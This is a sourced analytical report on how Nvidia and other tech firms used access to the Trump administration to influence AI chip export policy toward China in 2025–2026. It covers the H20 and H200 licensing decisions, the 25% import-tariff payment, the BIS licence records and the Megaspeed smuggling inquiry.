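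Such pledges usually commit a company to less new spending than the headline figures suggest, because the figures are upper limits spread over years, they usually include partners' money, and much of the spending might have happened anyway. On 9 April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, according to YAC News' *Trump approved Nvidia China chip sales after intelligence warning* (2026). Five days later, Nvidia announced that it and its manufacturing partners would produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States. Huang had also argued against such restrictions at a donors' dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Nvidia still took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 chips and purchase commitments, and the restriction lasted until July.

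The pledge did let Huang present Nvidia as part of Trump's plan to revive American manufacturing. "All of my conversations with the president are about manufacturing in America," he told reporters that October, according to Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is Trump's biggest ally in tech*. The two men had other matters to settle, so this can't be literally true, but it indicates how he wanted Trump to see the company. Trump now seems to agree. When he defended Huang's return as chief executive in late 2026, he argued that the country had to protect its most brilliant people. By then the administration was seeking out the company, and Vice President JD Vance called Huang to offer Nvidia's board assurances about him.

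Foreign trips give executives many hours near the president and his cabinet. Huang, Altman and Musk all appeared in Riyadh during Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia in May 2025, and Huang travelled with Trump in China in 2026. The China trip came up in Congress when Nvidia's general counsel testified that Alice Huang, whose relationship with Jensen Huang later led to his resignation, had asked him for a job in government relations during the trip, according to Meeks in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). But an invitation to travel with the president is already a form of access, so trips better explain how a relationship deepens than how it starts.

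### Investors in office

Some officials come from the industry and already know its leaders. *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump Announcing the Appointment* (Trump, 2024) named the investor David Sacks to guide policy on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks had worked at the payments company PayPal with Musk and Peter Thiel, and he remained a partner in his own firm, Craft Ventures. He could do both jobs because he was a special government employee, an unpaid temporary adviser limited to 130 days of work in twelve months. In a letter, lawmakers asked whether he had exceeded that limit (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

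Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks waivers for both AI and cryptocurrency in March 2025. In response to claims of a conflict, it said he had sold or was selling most of the relevant assets, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work, according to *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a *New York Times* investigation. Sacks said the job had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflicts. Trump had fired that office's director a month before the cryptocurrency waiver, as The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* reports. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers a sham.

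Sacks and his firm kept more than 400 investments in companies with ties to AI. By 2025 a great many technology companies had some tie to AI, and the count doesn't measure what the stakes were worth. He had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. His remaining interests probably gave him more reason to want light regulation in general than to help a particular frontier developer, though he may well have wanted light regulation anyway. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a fierce opponent of Sacks on AI, told NPR that he worried less about Sacks's conflicts of interest than about his judgement.

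While Sacks was in the post, the administration loosened limits on chip sales to China, and Huang has acknowledged being in contact with him. Sacks left in March 2026 to become co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers (The Straits Times, *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*). The council's members include Huang, Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD (crypto.news, *David Sacks ends czar term and joins White House tech council*). Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, came from Andreessen Horowitz and helped shape Trump's AI action plan. He announced his departure in June (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*).

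President Trump also has a financial interest in Nvidia's success. His accounts bought up to $1 million of its shares on 6 January 2026, a week before the H200 rule came out, according to YAC News. His representatives said independent managers made the purchase. Trump had announced the policy a month earlier, so the purchase did not depend on secret knowledge of it.

### The routes compared

| Company | Route | Date | Amount |
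|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | US production pledge, with partners | April 2025 | Up to $500 billion |
| Nvidia | Ballroom | October 2025 | $25 million |
| Nvidia | Huang's trip with Trump to China | 2026 | – |
| OpenAI | Altman's gift to the inauguration | Announced December 2024 | $1 million |
| OpenAI | Stargate, with SoftBank, Oracle and others | January 2025 | Up to $500 billion |
| OpenAI | Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. | September 2025 | $25 million |
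| xAI | Musk's election spending | 2024 | Over $250 million |
| xAI | Musk's work in the White House | 2025 | – |
| Google | Ballroom, through a legal settlement with Trump | 2025 | $22 million |
| Microsoft | Ballroom | By September 2026 | $10 million |
| Meta | Inauguration | Announced December 2024 | $1 million |
| Meta | Ballroom | By September 2026 | $5 million |
| Amazon | Inauguration | Announced December 2024 | $1 million |
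| Amazon | Ballroom | By September 2026 | $5 million |

Nvidia and OpenAI each used several routes within a year, so it is hard to attribute their later access to any one route. Google's payment settled a lawsuit that Trump had brought against YouTube, and so was not really a gift.

Anthropic has also spent heavily on politics, but not on the president's projects. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* that Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were already helping to lead a $100 million campaign against tougher AI laws. Anthropic was therefore funding opposition to one of Trump's largest donors and the former employer of one of his AI advisers.

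## How did Nvidia win permission to sell chips to China?

Nvidia tried several of these routes in 2025. Between April and December, the administration restricted sales of the H20 to China, then allowed them, refused to allow sales of a weakened Blackwell chip, and approved the H200. Jensen Huang had access to Trump throughout, so the refusals are as useful as the approvals for judging what that access achieved.

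### The H20 ban and its reversal

Huang met Trump at the White House on 31 January 2025, eleven days into the new term (Lai, Hawkins and Wingrove, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Huang meets Trump at White House on Friday*). That month the Chinese developer DeepSeek had startled the industry with a chatbot, and Nvidia's H20s were among the chips DeepSeek used. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the H20. Officials spent months preparing the controls.

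The controls on Nvidia's H20 chip were ready by early April. On the Friday before officials could impose them, Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that cost $1 million a head. The White House then put the plan on hold, according to two anonymous sources in KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, an NPR report. One of them said the change came after Nvidia had promised new investment in American data centres. But NPR could not establish whether Huang spoke to Trump that evening, and a third source attributed the delay to a staff shortage at BIS after many senior officials had left.

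If the dinner won Nvidia a reprieve, it lasted only a few days. Commerce imposed the licence requirement on 9 April, and the White House also blocked the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's smaller rival AMD. Nvidia at first expected a charge of $5.5 billion, according to TRT Global's *Nvidia reia vânzarea cipurilor H20 către China*. Its Chinese customers had anticipated the restriction and bought $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year.

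Huang criticised export controls throughout the spring but avoided criticising Trump. In Taipei in May he called the controls "a failure", but he was referring to Biden's restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*. On an earnings call later that month he criticised the H20 decision and mentioned Trump by name only to praise him, Fortune (2025) noted.

In July Huang met Trump at the White House, and the government then assured Nvidia that it would grant licences. Fortune (2025) cited *New York Times* reporting that Huang had lobbied for months, with David Sacks as an ally. However, Washington and Beijing had agreed a trade framework the month before. TRT Global reported that under this framework the United States could ease its limits on technology exports, while China would ease its rules on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

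According to Mezha's *Трамп передумав розділяти NVIDIA*, Trump told an AI summit on 23 July that he had considered breaking up Nvidia until his advisers said rivals would need at least ten years to catch up. He added that he understood why once he got to know Huang. By this account, Nvidia's importance had protected it before Huang built a relationship with Trump.

The promised licences still took more than three weeks to arrive. Huang met Trump again on Wednesday 6 August, and the government granted the licences that Friday, according to a US official whom CNN quoted in a report on KION. Under the deal, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. He recalled telling Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something" (KNAU, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%*, 2025).

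Nvidia gained little from the reversal. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia stopped making it in late August, Business Standard reported.

### Blackwell refused, the H200 allowed

Trump said at the same August press conference that he might allow sales of a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30–50%, according to Capital Brief. At the end of October Huang was still hoping to sell Blackwell chips in China. In November the White House refused to allow even a cut-down version. Nvidia had pledged its ballroom money by then, and Huang had been cultivating the president for most of a year.

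The H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell, but allowing its sale was a much larger concession than allowing the H20's. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20, as measured under US export rules. Some White House officials had security concerns about selling it to China, according to The National (2025).

Huang met Trump in Washington on 3 December. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that they discussed export controls, but Huang would not give details and said he had "no clue" whether Beijing would let Chinese firms buy the H200. He also met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that he supported export control and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". But he was also pressing senators to drop a provision that would have made sales to China harder. A year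 later, Warren said Huang had succeeded in keeping new chip restrictions out of the annual defence bill, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

Five days after the meeting, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, as Boak (2025) reported in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips*. The meeting may have helped to finish the review, but it could not have started it, because the review was already under way in November.

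### From 50% to 25%

The best account of the bargaining is Huang's sworn interview with the House committees on 1 December 2026. Cameron (2026) quotes the transcript in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. "President Trump started at 50 percent, and I thought 50 percent was too high," Huang said. He suggested 15%, the same rate as for the H20. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that."

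Giving up half of the revenue from H200 sales to China would have made it difficult for Nvidia to earn a profit on them, Huang said, according to Focus' *Трамп вимагав половину доходу Nvidia від продажу H200 Китаю*. The reduction from 50% to 25% saved Nvidia $250 million on every $1 billion of sales. A licensing officer could not have offered this reduction, because the ordinary procedure involves no payment to negotiate. The reduction is therefore the most direct evidence that Huang's access made a difference.

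Huang may have won less than it appears, though. He had talked Trump down from 20% to 15% in August, so Trump may have opened at 50% expecting to come down again. By Huang's account, Trump also saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States", so the money may have been one of his reasons for allowing them. If so, Nvidia's willingness to pay mattered more than Huang's bargaining skill.

Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us" and put the market at about $100 billion a year, twice his May 2025 estimate. At that size, paying 25% to return would be a good deal for Nvidia, provided that Beijing allowed the purchases.

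### How often did Huang and Trump talk?

In December 2025, shortly after the H200 decision, Lutnick told CNBC that Huang and Trump had discussed the chip "more than a dozen times" before the decision, according to Asianet Newsable. Huang later gave a very different account under oath, recalling a handful of conversations a year on all subjects. According to Hindustan Times' *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers*, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, understood the frequency to be "maybe once or twice a quarter", which would be four to eight times a year.

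Some of the gap may come from how each man counted. Huang was describing a typical year before the smuggling controversy became public in October 2026, so his figure may not reflect a burst of calls during the H200 talks. Lutnick may have included group meetings, or conversations about chips in general. He also had a motive to report more conversations, since he was defending a disputed decision that looked more careful if the president had discussed it often. Huang was facing lawmakers who suspected him of having too much influence, which gave him a motive to report fewer.

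Huang's number for his meetings with Trump looks low. News reports place the two at the same meeting or event at least eight times in 2025, once at Mar-a-Lago, once in Riyadh and six times in Washington. Several of these were public events with little time for private talk, but the count leaves out their phone calls. Huang's deleted messages might have shown whether his number was right.

Conversations with the president were a small part of Nvidia's contact with the government. The company's general counsel, Tim Teter, led a $10 million lobbying push and spoke to officials, including Lutnick, several times a day, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. So even an exact record of Huang's calls would not show how much of the result was due to him rather than his staff.

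### Why the payment became an import tariff

The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for services, but only within limits. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the cargo's value, which was a poor guide to how much an exporter used the harbour. A percentage of Nvidia's revenue is a similarly poor guide to how much the company uses government services.

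The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is a second obstacle because it bars fees for licence applications, as Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* explains. Huang insisted that the H200 payment was a licence fee and not a share of revenue, an awkward description given what the act forbids. A government lawyer could argue that the act covers only the application and not the later sale. The lawyer could also argue that Nvidia agreed to pay, though an agreement is not really voluntary when a company cannot get a licence without paying.

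Teter had objected to the H20 payment, warning Nvidia that it had no lawful way to simply hand over profits to the government, according to Gregory Meeks in The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. The administration therefore designed a different mechanism for the H200. The chips are made in Taiwan and could go straight to China, but they must first enter the United States for a security review and incur a 25% import tariff before Nvidia can export them to an approved buyer.

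The charge now applies to imports, which the federal government may tax, and Congress has given presidents wide powers over tariffs. Meeks calls the arrangement a way around the Constitution. A court might agree, since the chips enter the country only to be re-exported. But someone would have to sue, and Nvidia, which has the clearest grounds as the importer, would be challenging a condition of the permission it had spent a year seeking.

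### Should Chinese developers depend on American chips?

Huang said on Chinese state television in July 2025 that China will advance in AI with or without Nvidia, according to a transcript of the interview by Geopolitechs. He argues that if Chinese developers cannot buy American chips, they will use Chinese ones, mainly from Huawei, and write their software for those chips. Huawei would then earn more, its engineers would learn faster, and it would eventually compete with American companies in other countries. If Nvidia can sell to these developers, in his view, they will remain partly dependent on American technology, and their money will pay for Nvidia's research.

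Lutnick said this was Huang's central argument to Trump about the H200. Cabinet members had been making it in public since the summer. Lutnick dismissed the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not want Huawei to build a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's infrastructure projects abroad, according to Fortune (2025).

Opponents reply that China gets the computing power immediately but may never become dependent on American technology. Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) reports that members of both parties fear Beijing will use the chips to strengthen its military. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told NPR that even the H20 was better than many, perhaps most, Chinese chips, and that China could not make enough of its own. Each imported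 chip therefore adds to a scarce supply. By November 2026, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to buyers including Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

Huang's response to the military objection weakens his own argument. In April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what would happen if China used Nvidia's chips to train a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Huang said that Mythos had needed a fairly ordinary amount of computing power, which was "abundantly available in China", according to NDTV's *Turning China Into Enemy Not The Best Answer*. If so, the sales would do little harm, but Chinese developers would also have little need for Nvidia. If good chips are scarce in China, developers do depend on Nvidia, and selling to them speeds up their work. Huang could answer that developers depend on Nvidia because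 of software and habit, and would prefer its chips even if they had enough of their own, which is plausible for a company free to choose its supplier.

The Chinese government discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 and later restricted imports of the H200. In May 2026, just after travelling to Beijing with Trump, Huang said that Nvidia's forecast included no revenue from China, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. He blames earlier American controls for pushing China towards self-sufficiency, and they probably added to the pressure. But it's hard to see how selling more chips creates lasting dependence if Beijing is determined to prevent it.

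The argument could also justify selling more powerful chips, with no obvious limit. Officials first used it for a chip they described as obsolete, then for one six times as powerful. Huang told the committees that selling Blackwell chips to China would also be good for America, according to the index the House Foreign Affairs Committee published with the transcript.

### Access, AMD and Beijing

| Date | Decision | Last known contact between Huang and Trump | Relations with Beijing |
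|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | Mar-a-Lago dinner, days earlier | Trade war |
| July 2025 | Government promises H20 licences | Meeting that month | Trade framework agreed in June |
| 8 August 2025 | H20 licences granted, for 15% | Meeting two days earlier | Framework in place |
| November 2025 | Cut-down Blackwell refused | Uncertain | Truce agreed in late October |
| 8 December 2025 | H200 allowed, for 25% | Meeting five days earlier | Truce in place |

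Every approval in the table came soon after a meeting, but so did the April restriction, if the dinner counts as a meeting. Access was clearly not enough to get Nvidia everything it wanted. It also does not explain why the White House refused Blackwell and allowed the H200 within about a month, when Huang wanted both.

Payment does not explain the difference either. Huang testified that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25% of Blackwell sales, but a year after the refusal those sales were still hypothetical. The most likely reason is the chip's capability. Trump was willing to sell China an older generation but not the newest, and neither contact nor money had changed his position by the end of 2026.

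AMD's experience shows that Nvidia did not simply receive a personal favour. Fortune's *We negotiated a little deal* (2025) reported that the government blocked both companies' chips in April 2025, released both in August and charged both 15%. The later rule on the H200 also covers comparable chips from any American maker. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, played a much smaller public role, so one might conclude that access made no difference.

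But AMD may have benefited from Huang's access. According to Meeks, Teter testified that other chip companies had little to do with designing the H200 arrangement and followed what Nvidia was doing. If Huang persuaded Trump to change a policy that applied to the whole industry, AMD would have got the same result without asking. The comparison therefore can't separate a president who ignored Huang from one who listened to him and then treated his competitors equally. (Meeks himself believes that officials wrote the rules for Nvidia and made them general only for the sake of appearances.)

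Trade policy is the strongest rival explanation. Beijing had responded to Trump's tariffs by stopping rare-earth exports, halting production in American and European industries. Fortune judged that this pressure had probably helped Nvidia's and AMD's chips return to the Chinese market. The timing fits, since the H20 reversal followed the June framework and the H200 review followed the October truce. But the White House refused to allow Blackwell exports just after the truce, so improved relations did not automatically lead to approval of more advanced chips.

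If the H20 sales were a concession that Beijing had bargained hard for, it is also strange that Beijing told its companies to avoid the chips weeks later. It may have been holding out for something better, or wanted Washington to give way on the principle. But the sales seem to have mattered more to Nvidia than to China, and Trump described the H20 decision as "a release" he was giving Huang.

The administration's existing views cannot explain the H20 decision, because officials had prepared the restriction for months and imposed it before changing their minds between April and July. The trade talks probably made it useful to release some technology, and Huang, with Sacks's help, gave the president a reason to think that releasing the H20 would benefit the United States. Huang probably could not have done this as well through hired lobbyists.

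Trump still associates Nvidia's Jensen Huang with the argument that chip restrictions will lead China to develop and make its own chips. When reporters asked in December 2026 how to stop companies evading the restrictions, Trump said many people wanted to lift them for that reason. He said he understood that view too, and that it was Jensen's, according to TVN24's *Trump tłumaczy swoje naciski w sprawie powrotu szefa Nvidii*.

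## What happened when the decision reached the licensing office?

After Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025, officials still had to change the licensing policy, agree conditions and approve individual buyers before Nvidia could ship any H200 chips to China. Most of this work fell to BIS and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary of commerce who ranks below the cabinet. Nvidia's main negotiator was its general counsel, Tim Teter. Jensen Huang's access to the president could affect decisions at this level only if officials knew about it and took it into account.

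### The January rule

Case-by-case review replaced the presumption of denial on 15 January 2026. It applies to chips below two limits, one on memory speed and one on total processing performance, the measure of computing power in US export rules. The performance limit is 21,000, and the H200 scores about 16,000. Both the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, qualify.

An exporter who wants this treatment must make nine certifications. It must protect American orders, stay under the volume cap, arrange an independent test and confirm that no military user will have the chips or rent time on them. The buyer must screen its own customers and describe its physical security. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of any cloud customers from China or seven other places. The buyer also needs BIS's agreement to pass models trained on the chips to anyone the licence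 does not cover.

Some of these conditions are looser than they sound. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the laboratory test a sample from each batch, and the test confirms only what the chip can do. The volume cap is half of everything Nvidia has shipped to American customers since the chip's launch, so the company had a large allowance on the first day. The ban on military users relies on definitions in the export regulations, not on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so being on that list does not automatically disqualify a buyer.

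The rule does not mention the 25% payment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that an import tariff, introduced in parallel, collects it.

Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Huang had been making a similar argument for months. But an under secretary was unlikely to contradict the president in a press release, so the statement is weak evidence of what Kessler or his staff believed.

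### "He wants this to go fast"

In January, Teter joined a call with more than a dozen officials working on the terms for H200 exports. He told them he had been in a meeting with Trump and Huang about the subject. "He wants this to go fast," Teter said, and the line went quiet. According to Freedom Bunker, Semafor reported this on 13 November 2026, citing people with access to a detailed account of the call.

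The officials wanted chip sellers to know who a buyer's cloud customers were before shipping anything, which Teter called a deal-killer. The officials also wanted sellers to vet anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia pushed to raise that threshold to tens of thousands, or billions of dollars' worth, and asked the officials to limit end-of-life conditions to chips already under export controls. In another exchange, which Semafor saw, Teter accused officials of misrepresenting Trump's policies and scolded them for not carrying out his agenda.

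BIS replied that agencies routinely work with individual companies on licence conditions, that these often change in response to legitimate business concerns, and that the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce sign off on the final versions. Such negotiation is normal, and an exporter may know better than officials whether a condition is workable. But few exporters can tell officials what the president has just said to them. Approval by four departments is also a weaker safeguard if their officials all hear the same message.

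The remark's effect is unclear. The January rule requires a list of cloud customers, so Nvidia did not get rid of that idea altogether. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia had its first licence, for a small number of chips, by late February. That was about six weeks after the rule, which is quick for a bureau whose processing times were at a 30-year high. Yet Nvidia says review and licensing took more than half a year in all. Officials also knew from Trump's public announcement that he wanted the sales, so they might have hurried without the remark.

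Teter brought Chinese buyers into the negotiation too. He testified on 2 December 2026 that Kessler had sent him the proposed national security conditions early in the year, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu, and combined their edits into one position. At Kessler's request, he then joined a call among government agencies to explain it. (This may have been the call that Semafor described.)

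The committee's summary puts this under a heading about Chinese military companies helping to write the conditions. That goes further than the testimony, because, as Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) points out, it is not clear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. Commerce defended the process as "longstanding practice" and said the resulting conditions protected national security. However, the practice it described was talking to licence applicants, and Alibaba and ByteDance were the customers the conditions were supposed to restrain.

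According to Teter, Kessler asked for his help, so Nvidia did not need the president's help to get this hearing. An official may still be more accommodating to a company he knows the president favours.

### One chip in four

House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Brian Mast released the licence records on 19 November 2026, using a power that Congress seldom uses (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%, across 21 applications by 11 May, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

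Four of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. Together they received permission to buy 272,000 chips, 31% of the total. The table's figures come from the records and from Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | Share approved | Joined the Pentagon's list |
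|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100% | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | 8% | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 100% | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% | June 2026 |
| All others | About 2.25 million | 607,868 | 27% | – |
| Total | 3.4 million | 879,868 | 26% | – |

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, called the four companies' combined 31% share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. But only Tencent, with a 17% share, was formally on the Pentagon's list when Commerce approved the sales. The Pentagon had added the other three in February and then withdrawn the updated list, so officials had at least some warning about them.

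Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, drew the opposite conclusion from the same records. He told CNBC that approving one chip in four did not look like approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But the low percentage may not reflect much scrutiny of the buyers. US terms limited each customer to 75,000 chips, according to Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), and Alibaba received exactly that number. Tencent received 150,000, about 75,000 each from Nvidia and AMD, so the limit seems to have applied to each supplier separately. Alibaba's request alone accounts for more than a third of the chips that BIS did not approve. A uniform limit would have cut its order by that much even without any scrutiny of Alibaba.

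The committee also found that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". Yet Nvidia's applications named two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Chinese buyers had asked it to use. *New York Times* reporters found empty offices at both addresses and ownership ties to firms under US sanctions. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, calls them fake companies. It is unclear whether BIS approved sales through them. According to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports*, the *Financial Times* reported that Mast said it had, but other outlets quote him as saying "if" it had. When lawmakers asked Teter about the two firms, he questioned whether diversion within China mattered. It matters under the January rule because the rule depends on knowing which Chinese organisation has the chips.

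AMD did well from the same process. Based on the figures in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026), its licences for ByteDance, Tencent's subsidiary and the ride-hailing company DiDi cover about 225,000 chips, a quarter of everything BIS approved. Licensing officers therefore don't appear to have favoured Nvidia over its main rival, despite Huang's much closer relationship with Trump.

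### How many chips arrived?

Very few of the approved chips had reached China by the summer. The records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May. Three days later, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese firms had permission to buy the H200 but that none had received any. Kessler told the House committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

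The Chinese government was the main obstacle. In January it had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, but buyers later pulled back after official guidance. Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April that China's government wanted its companies to invest in domestic chips. One of Reuters' sources said that unspecified changes on the American side had partly triggered the shift, so the licence conditions may also have put some buyers off.

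Huang's access to Trump may have helped a little here. He was not on the original list for Trump's trip to Beijing in May, but Trump invited him and picked him up in Alaska on the way. China first allowed H200 sales in the following quarter, when they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the three months to October they reached $2.4 billion, or 2.2% of that revenue. A 25% share for the US government would be about $600 million.

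Even this figure may overstate what Chinese developers could use. In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That is roughly as many as Commerce had licensed, so some of the chips in Hong Kong may already have counted as sold. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Nvidia said on 17 November it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason.

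The licences also did not keep the chips from every buyer the government wanted to exclude. Reuters found that a Chinese university with deep ties to the military bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

BIS also investigates breaches of export controls, so Nvidia dealt with it both as a licence applicant and as the supplier of a company under suspicion. That company was Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of smuggling some of the chips to China, which Megaspeed denies.

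In 2025, police in Singapore questioned Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, and barred her from leaving the country. Teter testified that he learned by email of a meeting between her, a Megaspeed lawyer, Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives about the Singapore investigation. He understood that his colleagues wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and shortly afterwards to Kessler, who directed him to the enforcement officials on the case. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

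The Justice Department took control of the inquiry soon afterwards. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some officials there worried that Kessler's contact with Nvidia "had tainted the investigation". Commerce says that Kessler never ordered anyone to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia says that Teter was offering information and trying to help stop illegal shipments. But Bloomberg reported that the Megaspeed sales figure Nvidia gave the government was about 50,000 chips too low.

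Teter also says he didn't know at the time that Jensen and Alice Huang had a personal relationship. When lawmakers asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her, he said one "must consider the possibility".

Nvidia's measures against Megaspeed are also in dispute. The company says it cut off all sales in June 2025, while Teter testified that he ordered a block in October. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, said Megaspeed had been on an internal no-sell list "for years", according to CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*. According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Teter testified that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers who distribute its products about the block, which is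 one possible explanation for the imports.

The other open question is why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List, Commerce's blacklist of foreign organisations, in mid-November 2026. Officials had considered adding it as early as spring 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US trade representative had favoured a listing "for months". By one account, he confronted Lutnick about it in the White House Situation Room on 5 November, but Commerce denies the exchange took place.

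Commerce's inaction fits the suspicion that it was protecting Nvidia's business. Commerce might also have wanted to avoid disturbing a criminal case, though that is less convincing if the trade representative and three departments wanted to go ahead. If Nvidia hoped to slow the investigation, it may have made things worse for itself, because the case moved to a department where Kessler had no authority.

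The American and Singaporean investigations were continuing in early December 2026, according to Cyprus Mail, and the Justice Department's is criminal. After years of denials, Huang told lawmakers on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*. He said he knew of no diversion by Megaspeed. California's attorney general has separately demanded information from Nvidia about whether it misled investors and the public.

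### November 2026 as a test

Huang resigned on Thursday 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. The following Monday, BIS released its strictest chip rule of Trump's second term. This sequence is roughly what one would expect if his access had been holding back regulation.

The rule restricts remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies that could not import them had been renting in other countries. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that such rentals provide two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Exporters now need a licence to supply any foreign data centre that they know will give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90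 days to get a licence.

Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule tightens controls on factories that make chips for Chinese designers and formally repeals Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so McGuire expects Chinese companies to rent computing power in Virginia until Commerce closes that gap.

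The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Kress said the rule would not affect total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. Either way, the rule affected far more of Nvidia's business than the H200 licences did.

The rule is 132 pages long, too long to have been written over a weekend, so officials must have drafted most of it while Huang still had his job and his access. His resignation could at most have affected when the rule came out, not what is in it.

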